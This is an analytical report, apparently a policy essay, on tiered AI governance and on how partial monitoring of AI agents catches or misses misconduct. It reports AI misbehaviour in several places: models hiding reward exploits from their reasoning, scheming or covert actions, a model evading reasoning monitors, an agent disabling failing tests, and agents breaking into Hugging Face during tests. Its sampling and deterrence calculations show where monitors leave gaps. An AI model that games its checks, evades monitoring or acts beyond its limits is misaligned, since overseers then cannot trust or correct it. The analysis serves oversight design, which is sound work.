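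Deciding whether a model has reached a level takes judgment as well as test scores. Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs all the evidence and can either decide whether the model crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

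Competition can also weaken the rules for a given level. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. To do so, it must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

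### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

Astra was the first model that might have reached the upper level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in cybersecurity. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

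OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring tier that depended on the model's capability, the kind of work and whether the model could act on other systems. By 18 August, OpenAI required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and all tests, if they involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covered any use with tools. A significant number of Astra workloads remained paused while OpenAI moved them to more secure environments.

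OpenAI made the designation on 1 September. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

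OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also turned an ordinary user's access to a well-defended operating system into full control.

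The results are impressive, but the written test requires "many" systems and "all severity levels", and the published account describes only one browser and one operating system in detail. OpenAI relied on its judgement of the whole investigation. It read the evidence cautiously, but a company in a hurry could use the same vague wording to rate its model only High.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt. It paused some work on Astra and let the rest continue under the new controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for a future version. OpenAI complied if those controls amounted to the missing Critical standard. But it had published them as a list of measures, and on 18 August it was still promising to revise the framework, so outsiders had no standard to check them against. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards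 were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later.

### The European Union's two sets of tiers

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems by purpose and general-purpose models by capability. It bans a few uses of AI systems, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must disclose that some other systems, such as chatbots, are AI, and most uses have no special duties. A provider can argue that a system on the high-risk list does only a narrow or preparatory task and so does not belong there. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it.

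The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can present evidence that its model should not have this label. The European Commission can also apply the label to a model below this threshold, using criteria such as the model's abilities and its number of business users. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

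The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes systems and models built solely for scientific research, as well as research and development done before a product reaches the market. Its treatment of internal use is less clear. The Act covers a company that puts a high-risk system into service for its own use, but the duties on general-purpose models mostly depend on placing a model on the market. The Act's introductory text suggests that a model used for purely internal processes falls outside those duties if the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further on internal use, and Delaney and colleagues list it with the California and New York laws as a framework that addresses such use.

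### California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. The bill does not mention the compute used to train a larger model whose answers the developer used as training data.

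Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding these duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet this definition but not OpenAI's much higher threshold for severe harm.

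A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model on release, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the publication duty applies only on release, a laboratory with no revenue could use a very powerful model internally for years with few obligations to the state unless it had a critical incident to report.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation, so internal use has separate rules. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. An earlier draft would have made the assessments public, but legislators replaced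 this with confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

According to the same analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm. Loss of control of a model now counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Suppose an internal agent escapes and steals another company's customer records, but nobody is hurt. The developer would have to report this if the agent had deceived the developer to defeat its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the agent had just found an open network connection, the escape might not be reportable.

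New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A company that found a cheaper way to do the same training could have fallen below the cost threshold. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also uses the same $500 million threshold for large developers as California, and California's definition of "deploy". Unlike in California, a developer needs the agreement of the state office that runs the scheme to report on internal use less often than every three months.

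New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and lawyers describe its geographical reach differently. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says it applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says it covers developers that make their models available there. The firm adds that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not covered. A bank could therefore run thousands of agents on another company's model without becoming a frontier developer, regardless of what the agents did.

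The California and New York laws both exclude lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, but neither has a general exemption for military work. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, so a government agency that trained its own model would not be a frontier developer.

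| | Main dividing line | Internal use | Research | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act: systems** | Purpose | Inside if the company puts a covered system into service for itself | Outside if solely scientific, or before release | Outside if exclusively military, defence or national security |
| **EU AI Act: general-purpose models** | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Partly unclear; the code of practice addresses it | Outside if solely scientific, or before release | The exclusion concerns systems, so a model also sold for civilian use stays inside |
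| **California's SB 53** | 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Inside for large developers, with separate duties | No general exemption | Partly outside |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | As in California | Inside for large developers, with separate duties | The definitions do not exempt a company's research | Partly outside |

### One unreleased model under every scheme

Suppose a developer based in San Francisco earned $10 billion last year and has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Tests put the model's hacking skills at High. No customer can use the model, but 500 agents running on it write code for the company's next one.

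OpenAI's framework would cover these agents if they were a substantial advance in capability, because it includes significant agents that the company uses only internally. The High rating would require protection against theft, and 500 agents would probably count as a large-scale deployment that needs safeguards against misalignment. If the model had reached High only in biology, safeguards against misuse would not be required until outsiders could use it.

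Anthropic's Covered Model scheme would leave out a model that no customer can use. All six models on Anthropic's published list of designated models are available to at least some customers. The scheme's rules cover what happens to data wherever Anthropic offers the model, so little in them would apply to one it doesn't offer. Daybreak's access rules also apply only to customers.

The European classes consider use and compute separately. Writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the agents would have no special duties on that ground. The compute is 30 times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but the model is not on the market. The developer could call the coding an internal process, and a regulator could reply that code for the next model is essential to a product the company sells.

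Under California's law, the model counts as a frontier model and the company as a large developer. Running the agents does not count as deployment, so the company does not have to publish a report on the model. Its framework must still address internal use, and it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. New York's law would require much the same from January 2027, if it applies to a model that never leaves California. On Davis Wright Tremaine's reading, it probably does, as long as the company makes other frontier models available in New York. Pozza and colleagues' wording makes this less certain, because this model may not have been developed, deployed or operated there.

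Small changes to the facts would greatly change which legal duties apply. If the developer had reached the same capability with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would fall outside both state laws but still be well above the EU's threshold. If the company had no revenue, it would not have to send either state a summary. In both cases, the agents would be just as capable and just as able to damage the company's code.

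### Silicon Valley Bank and the size threshold

American bank regulation has long used tiers, with stricter rules for larger banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own role that April.

The review put the bank's management first among the causes. It also found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and were too slow to make it fix the problems they had found. Lighter rules contributed. A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's 2019 changes had raised the bank size at which many strict requirements began. The review also blamed a policy shift that made supervisors less assertive.

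The bank's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It moved into a stricter supervisory group in 2021, but the transition was slow, and the bank would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. The review estimated that under the older rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, which would have given supervisors a clear warning three months before it failed.

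The state AI laws have a similar delay. Their threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue passes $500 million in February does not become "large" until the following January. AI companies can grow faster than banks, and a model's capabilities can change in weeks.

The comparison with banks is limited because a bank's size is a fair measure of how much of other people's money it could lose, while a developer's revenue is a poor measure of what its models can do. Banks also report their assets regularly in a standard form, and their examiners can inspect the books. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, so its supervisors knew about many of its weaknesses. A regulator that receives a developer's summary of its own assessment has much less information. The government could also protect the bank's depositors after it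 failed, but nobody can take back stolen model weights.

The review therefore supports two narrower conclusions. A size threshold can leave a fast-growing company under rules designed for smaller companies. Moving the company into a stricter tier achieves little if supervisors are slow to act on what they find.

### Fixed lines and discretion

A fixed threshold lets a company know in advance which rules will apply and gives a regulator something definite to check. But it becomes outdated as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the state thresholds and barely above the EU's. A year later it will be below all of them. As companies spend more on training, the same threshold may also cover many models that are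 no longer remarkable.

California's legislators anticipated part of this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, considering whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department only makes recommendations, so only legislators can change the threshold. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

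Discretion lets a company act faster than any legislature could. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability. Anthropic can designate a model on the strength of a general advance in software engineering or scientific reasoning, without waiting for it to cross a numerical threshold. But Anthropic's definition compares a model with earlier generations, so several modest improvements might add up to a dangerous model without any of them being a "substantial step up". Anthropic would then have to notice the cumulative change and choose to act on it.

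The greater problem with discretion is that the company choosing the tier also bears the burden of a strict one. A strict designation can delay a release, use up computing power and drive away customers, as Anthropic feared its retention rule would. Companies also have some incentive to rate a model highly, because a high rating advertises its capability. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put their own models in a higher tier, so self-interest has not made these systems meaningless. But these cases provide no information about models that a company considered and left in a lower tier.

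Giving the decision to a public authority would remove much of the conflict of interest, but the authority would need people who can test models. The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries found that most were weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in institutions and organisation. An authority without testers would have to rely on the developer's results, so its decision would still depend on the company's judgement.

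The EU's scheme for general-purpose models comes closest to combining the two methods. Models above a compute threshold are presumed to belong in the stricter tier, and the regulator can add models below it. Providers can also argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong there, which helps companies with large but harmless models and those that can present their test results favourably. A stricter version would use discretion only to add models. Some harmless models would then face unnecessary rules, but developers could not argue for a lighter tier. Even this version would not cover the 500 coding agents if the law applied only to models on the market.

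## How much partial monitoring detects

A strict tier protects people only if its monitoring finds problems in time. Providers run inexpensive checks on all traffic, examine a sample, or do both, then send a small part to slower but better reviewers. What such a system misses depends on how much activity it examines, how often reviewers recognise a problem when they see it, and how often the problem occurs.

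### Layered review at OpenAI

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that combines screening with sampling to look for misalignment. OpenAI expanded the system considerably after the July break-in at Hugging Face. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news site, reports that it has four layers, the first using little computing power and each later one using more.

OpenAI's first layer of monitoring uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that means many false alarms. According to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site, the company is still finding out whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. It therefore also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes clear. This sample is a check on the probes, not the share of all activity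 that OpenAI reviews.

In the next layer, a reviewer model checks the agent's recent activity for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent takes over and can run code in an isolated environment to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI uses security investigators for cases that may need someone to step in, and alignment investigators for behaviour that deserves research even if it poses no immediate danger. For sensitive workloads, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation and decides whether to alert a person.

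Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model, so the 5% sample doesn't apply to them. The reviewer checks these workloads at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window (the text it can consider at once). OpenAI is moving towards checking them at least every 30 minutes.

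Human response times vary more. High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but there are too many false alarms for OpenAI to page staff about every workload around the clock. Diario TI reports that only frontier training alerts can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other workloads wait for working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of all hours, and an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically. OpenAI is also building a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

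OpenAI has adapted the system for some outside use of its most capable models. The adapted version can pause a conversation and alert the customer, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers.

Other developers have developed a similar design to detect misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes work by Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen the traffic and a language model examines what they flag. Anthropic's version reads both the request and the answer and looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's version reads only the request and looks for cyberattacks, which is a harder problem. Every method Google DeepMind tried still missed known jailbreaks more than 1% of the time.

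### Catching one event, or one of fifty

A short formula gives the value of a random sample. Let p be the share of activity that a reviewer examines, and let d be the detection rate, the chance that the reviewer recognises a bad event when examining it. The reviewer then catches any one event with probability pd and misses it with probability 1 − pd. If k events occur and the outcomes are independent, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − pd) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

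1 − (1 − pd)^k

With a 5% sample and a reviewer that recognises 80% of bad events, each bad event has a 4% chance of being caught (pd). The table shows how the chance of catching at least one grows with the number of events, and how much the reviewer affects it.

| Number of bad events | d = 80% | d = 50% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4% | 2.5% | 1% |
| **10** | 34% | 22% | 10% |
| **50** | 87% | 72% | 39% |
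| **100** | 98% | 92% | 63% |

Sampling works well for detecting repeated misbehavior but poorly for detecting a single act. If a coding agent disables a failing test once a day, a reviewer who checks a 5% sample of its actions and spots 80% of the violations in it will first catch the agent after about 25 days on average. That may be soon enough, because an engineer can restore the tests. But a thief who copies a model's weights needs to succeed only once, and the same review has a 4% chance of catching the theft.

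These figures are optimistic because they assume independence. The reviewer's 80% detection rate could come from always recognising four kinds of misconduct and never recognising a fifth. In that case, if fifty events are all of one kind, chosen at random from the five, the chance of catching at least one falls from 87% to 74%, and it cannot exceed 80% however many events occur. Fifty steps of a single attack may also be in one transcript, which the sample includes or omits as a whole.

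In a layered system, the random sample supplements the screen. Let s be the share of bad events that the probes flag. The reviewer sees all of those, plus 5% of the rest, so the chance of catching one event is:

d × [s + 0.05 × (1 − s)]

If the probes flag 90% of bad events and the reviewer recognises 80%, the detection rate is 72.4%, compared with 72.0% without the sample, so the sample adds almost nothing for misconduct that the probes can detect. If the probes cannot detect some new kind of misconduct, s is zero and the sample provides the whole 4%. That is low for any single event, but it gives OpenAI a way to discover a recurring problem that would otherwise go unnoticed indefinitely.

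Each later layer can also miss a real case. If the investigative agent passes on 90% of the real cases that reach it, the chance of catching an event falls from 72.4% to 65%. With the same invented rates, the chance is 72% for a workload that skips the probes, because it has one fewer layer that can miss a case. This may be why OpenAI uses the more expensive route for its training runs and coding agents, though NDTV Profit attributes the choice only to "the sensitivity of the probes".

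The later layers are needed because harmless activity is so common. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts are bad, and probes flag 90 of those and 1% of the others. With the random 5% sample added, the reviewer receives about 60,000 transcripts, five-sixths of them from the random sample. If it wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 200, it will raise about 300 false alarms and 72 real ones. A team that had to investigate every alert by hand would spend four-fifths of its time on false alarms, and would probably begin to read the alerts less carefully.

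### What an empty sample leaves open

Finding nothing in a sample does not show that nothing happened. Suppose a company reviews a 5% sample of a million items, and its reviewer recognizes 80% of the bad events in that sample. If 75 bad events were spread at random through the million items, the reviewer would catch three on average, but would catch none about 5% of the time. Finding none is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 75 missed events.

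The figure comes from the rule of three, a rule of thumb that divides 3 by pd, here 3 ÷ 0.04. A perfect reviewer would lower it only to about 60, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 95% of items that nobody examined. With a detection rate of only 20%, an empty sample is compatible with about 300 events.

The rule does not depend on the size of the service. A provider that examines 5% of a billion items and finds nothing also has to allow for about 75 events, although it has examined a thousand times as many items as the smaller provider. Seventy-five in a billion is a tiny rate, but whether it is acceptable depends on what the events are. Seventy-five rude answers in a million hardly matter, but 75 successful thefts of customers' passwords would be a serious failure. A statement that monitoring "found no evidence" of some behaviour means little without the share examined and the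 detection rate.

### How good the reviewers are

The 80% in these examples is an assumption. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but Diario TI notes that the company's account contains no detection rates. OpenAI does say that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two sister models, Terra and Luna. This was partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol.

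*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), an independent study of a related task from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests caution. It tested four kinds of lie detector: two probes that read a model's internal activity, one detector that used the probabilities the model gives to its words, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. Across 31 open-weight models of very different sizes, all four detectors did better on more capable models when the models were simply prompted to lie.

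The researchers then trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, and confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' reasoning. The probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on these models. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and Cooney and colleagues say this is partly because their method of confirming beliefs favoured those that show up in written reasoning. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

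Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed. If both are 82% and one answer in a thousand is a lie, a million answers will produce 820 correct alarms and about 180,000 false ones. Such a detector is useful for choosing what to examine next, but an alarm alone can't justify action.

OpenAI's probes have a broader task than detecting lies, and they feed a series of further checks, so these figures don't apply to its system. But the study gives good reason to doubt that probes will do as well on real examples as on staged ones, and it supports OpenAI's decision to sample what its probes pass.

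Planting known cases of misconduct gives a company only a rough estimate of its own detection rate. If its monitors catch 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Both tests cover only the kinds of misconduct that the testers thought to plant. The rate also changes as models change. According to thezvi's newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

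### When inspection deters

Monitoring can also deter misconduct if people expect that they might be caught. The inspection rate needed to deter them depends on how much they stand to gain from misconduct and to lose if caught.

Let g be the gain from a violation and F the penalty, and assume that a violator who is caught loses the gain as well as paying the penalty. With probability 1 − pd the violator keeps g, and with probability pd the violator pays F. A violation doesn't pay if the average result is zero or less:

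(1 − pd) × g − pd × F ≤ 0

Solving for p gives the lowest inspection rate that removes the incentive:

p ≥ g / (d × (g + F))

With a gain of 1, a detection rate of 80% and a penalty of 19, the inspector has to examine 6.25% of activity to deter violations. If the penalty is only 3, the inspector has to examine 31.25%. A 5% sample deters only if the penalty is at least 24 times the gain.

Severe penalties can therefore replace a lot of inspection, but only for users with something to lose. A bank that misuses Daybreak Red could lose its access, its reputation and perhaps its licence, while an anonymous user with a throwaway account only has to open another one. If the penalty is below a quarter of the gain, a reviewer that catches 80% of the violations it examines can't deter the violation even by examining everything. Identity checks help because they raise the penalty, F, that a violator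 faces.

A violator may also keep the gain after being caught, like a spy who has already sent the stolen file. The required rate is then g/(dF), which is 6.6% for a penalty of 19 and 41.7% for a penalty of 3.

The condition fits firms fairly well because they employ people to compare the cost of compliance with the risk of a fine. It fits individuals less well because many are honest without inspection and some are reckless despite it. For both, deterrence depends on the inspection rate they expect, so an inspector who examines 30% of activity but tells nobody may deter less than one who announces a 10% rate.

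### Why the same condition can't be assumed for models

A model may not know how likely a reviewer is to examine its work, and nobody has shown that it weighs the chance of a shutdown or further training as a trader weighs the chance of prison. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares models to traders to explain why scheming is hard to see. A trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks well looks as honest as one who obeys it, and more successful. The comparison doesn't show that penalties would deter a model.

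In training, a developer can impose something like a penalty by lowering the reward for bad behaviour. But OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their reward while leaving the evidence out of their written reasoning. If the reward falls only when the reasoning reveals misconduct, training can favour misconduct that the reasoning doesn't reveal. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example sets off its misalignment monitors, and keeps the example in training. In the formula, this sets F to zero. OpenAI gives up any deterrence a penalty might have produced so that the monitors can keep finding problems for people to fix.

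Other kinds of training can reduce misconduct. In the 2025 work, OpenAI and Apollo Research taught two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

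A fall in observed misconduct is hard to interpret if a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. Heavier monitoring would then improve its measured record without changing its unwatched behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring in training and deployment, and adversarial audits, because each method misses some problems.

### Coverage by traffic and coverage by harm

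The calculations so far use a single inspection rate, but a company with several tiers has several rates. The table shows how much coverage of traffic and coverage of expected harm can differ in an invented company with four classes of deployment.

| Class | Share of traffic | Share of expected harm | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public chat** | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| **Customers' agents** | 9% | 20% | 95% |
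| **Internal coding agents** | 0.9% | 30% | 90% |
| **Tests with safeguards removed** | 0.1% | 40% | 0% |
| **Whole company, by traffic** | | | **99.4%** |
| **Whole company, by expected harm** | | | **56%** |

The first total is the sum of each class's coverage multiplied by its share of traffic: 90 + 8.55 + 0.81 + 0 = 99.36. The second uses shares of expected harm instead: 10 + 19 + 27 + 0 = 56. A company could truthfully report that it monitors 99.36% of its traffic while 44% of the expected harm goes unmonitored.

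A manager whose target is coverage by traffic would also choose the wrong improvement. If the company closes the gaps among its customers' agents and internal coding agents, it monitors another 0.54% of its traffic and raises coverage by harm by four points. If it monitors the tests instead, it adds only 0.1% of its traffic but raises coverage by harm by 40 points.

A serious weakness of coverage by harm is that nobody can measure expected harm the way they can count requests. The shares in the table would come from the company's own risk estimates, and underestimating the harm from the unmonitored class would raise the score without any change in monitoring. A company can reduce this problem by publishing coverage for each class separately, so that readers can apply their own estimates. For example, a reader who thinks the unmonitored tests carry at least a quarter of the harm can conclude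 that coverage by harm is at most 75%.

Monitoring systems can also review less traffic than they are meant to. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring and found that about 10% of the internal Codex traffic it was meant to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

Neither measure accounts for depth of review. If the reviewers in the example recognise 80% of the harmful activity they examine, the company would detect about 45% of the expected harm. Even that figure overstates its protection, because some harm will be done before anyone can respond.

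A company that can't review everything can concentrate on the items most likely to be dangerous. OpenAI's LASER method, for example, uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the data most useful for evaluating safety. A targeted search like this will usually find more problems than a random sample of the same size. But it can't show how many problems remain in the items it skipped, because it skipped them because they looked safe. A small random sample from every class of items can provide that estimate, so it makes sense to use both methods.

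### Cleaner air on monitored days

Nobody has published a comparable field study of AI monitoring, but economists have studied partial monitoring in other settings, using instruments that could also measure the unmonitored part. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitoring sites measure the air on only one day in six, on a fixed cycle. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution at these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

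The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The schedule has nothing to do with the weather or the working week, so natural variation probably doesn't explain the difference. Zou found that polluters cut back briefly on monitored days, especially during periods of high pollution, when cities were more likely to break the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining.

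The fixed cycle weakens deterrence more than the low rate does. If inspectors chose one day in six at random, a polluter would face a 17% chance of inspection every day, and with perfect detection, a penalty of five times the gain would deter it. With a known schedule, the chance is 100% on one day and zero on the next five, so no penalty deters pollution on those five days. OpenAI's 5% sample avoids this problem because it is random.

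Polluters in that study took the schedule as given, while some local governments could also decide when their own monitors ran. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when officials expected bad air. They compared the dates of the shutdowns with the counties' air quality alerts, which come from official forecasts. They developed the method on a monitor in Jersey City, then applied it to more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters of monitors with the same suspicious timing in 14 metropolitan areas.

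A coincidence of dates can't prove what any official intended, and these areas are a minority. But the study is relevant to AI developers, who also run the monitors used to judge them and decide when to turn those monitors off. A regulator could use the same method to compare gaps in a developer's logs with the dates of its riskiest tests. Mu and colleagues also consider filling the gaps with satellite readings and estimates from other monitors. The closest equivalent inside an AI company is a network log kept by a different team, which keeps recording an agent's connections even if the behaviour monitor is off.

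### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect because it reports a randomised experiment. More than 600 Indonesian villages were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but Olken arranged for a randomly chosen group of villages to be told in advance that they would definitely be audited. Engineers then estimated what each finished road should have cost, based on local prices and the quantities of material in it. Olken subtracted these estimates from the spending reported in the villages' official accounts to calculate how much money had gone missing.

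Raising the audit rate from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. This is good evidence that people respond to the threat of inspection, even in a place with a lot of corruption. But a substantial amount of money still disappeared from villages that were certain to be audited. Under the deterrence condition, once p is 100%, any remaining incentive to steal must come from a low detection rate or a weak penalty. Some officials presumably expected the auditors to miss the theft, or expected little to happen if they found it.

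Some of the misconduct also changed form, as project leaders in the audited villages gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which is harder to identify as theft than a missing truckload of stone. Olken separately tested inviting more villagers to public meetings about the projects. This reduced missing wages, which workers could easily notice because the money was theirs, but it had little effect on missing materials, even though materials made up most of the spending.

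The experiment compared a very low monitoring rate with a rate of 100%, so its results don't show whether 5% or 30% would be enough, or how a model would respond. They do suggest that a provider should expect a partial improvement if it increases coverage of its customers without improving its reviewers or penalties.

### Activity that moves to the less-watched tier

These findings apply most directly to AI when people or firms can choose where they are monitored. An attacker who learns that a provider stores and searches requests in one tier may look for a tier that keeps no records. A product team with a deadline may describe its agent as an experiment if experiments get lighter review. If a provider tightens oversight of only one tier, some of the activity it wanted to catch will move to the others.

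Stronger monitoring of one tier can fail to increase the total number of attackers caught if some of them move to another tier. Suppose 90 attackers use a tier in which the provider catches 40% of them, and 10 use a tier in which it catches 4%, so that it catches about 36 in all. The provider then improves its monitoring of the first tier until it catches 72% there. If nobody moves, the total rises to about 65. If half of the 90 move to the second tier, the total falls to about 35. The figures for the first tier alone would still look excellent, because they would show fewer attackers and a much higher detection rate.

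A provider can benefit when an attacker moves to a less-watched tier if that tier offers only weaker models, because the attacker can do less damage there, even though the provider catches fewer people. This is part of the case for applying the strictest monitoring to the most capable models. The worst combination is a lightly monitored tier that offers the same model, because the attacker loses no capability by moving. Anthropic's temporary option of zero data retention for Fable comes close to this, although Anthropic decides who is eligible.

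A provider can look for attackers moving between tiers by examining a random sample of requests in every tier, including the ones it considers safe, and comparing the results before and after it changes the rules. Suppose it examines 5% of requests and detects 80% of the harmful ones in the sample. If 50 new attackers each make one harmful request, it would catch two of those requests on average. If they each make ten, it would catch about 20, enough to notice that something has changed. In a tier where it keeps no records and can't examine requests, it would learn of the change only from customers or victims.

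## Which deployments went unmonitored in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored more than 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. During a set of cybersecurity tests in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that those monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The March figure is consistent with this because it covered only coding traffic, and the tests were a different class of deployment.

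OpenAI's tests of capable models with reduced safeguards are the clearest known case of a dangerous deployment with little oversight. OpenAI ran them without the monitoring it used on agents doing ordinary programming. Oversight of other classes of deployment was more mixed.

### What the March figure measured

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, less than 0.1% of the coding traffic was outside the March system, and OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much real misconduct the monitors missed in everyday traffic. OpenAI still found the system useful because it found cases that staff would probably not have noticed.

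Later descriptions of the same monitoring suggest lower coverage. In August OpenAI said that before the incident it had covered "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use. According to METR and Redwood Research, 10% of Codex traffic may have gone unreviewed between May and July, a hundred times the gap that OpenAI reported in March. Coverage may have fallen as use grew, or the two figures may count different things. Diario TI reported that the monitor skipped one kind of event within a session, so a count of monitored sessions could have looked complete even though parts of them had not been checked.

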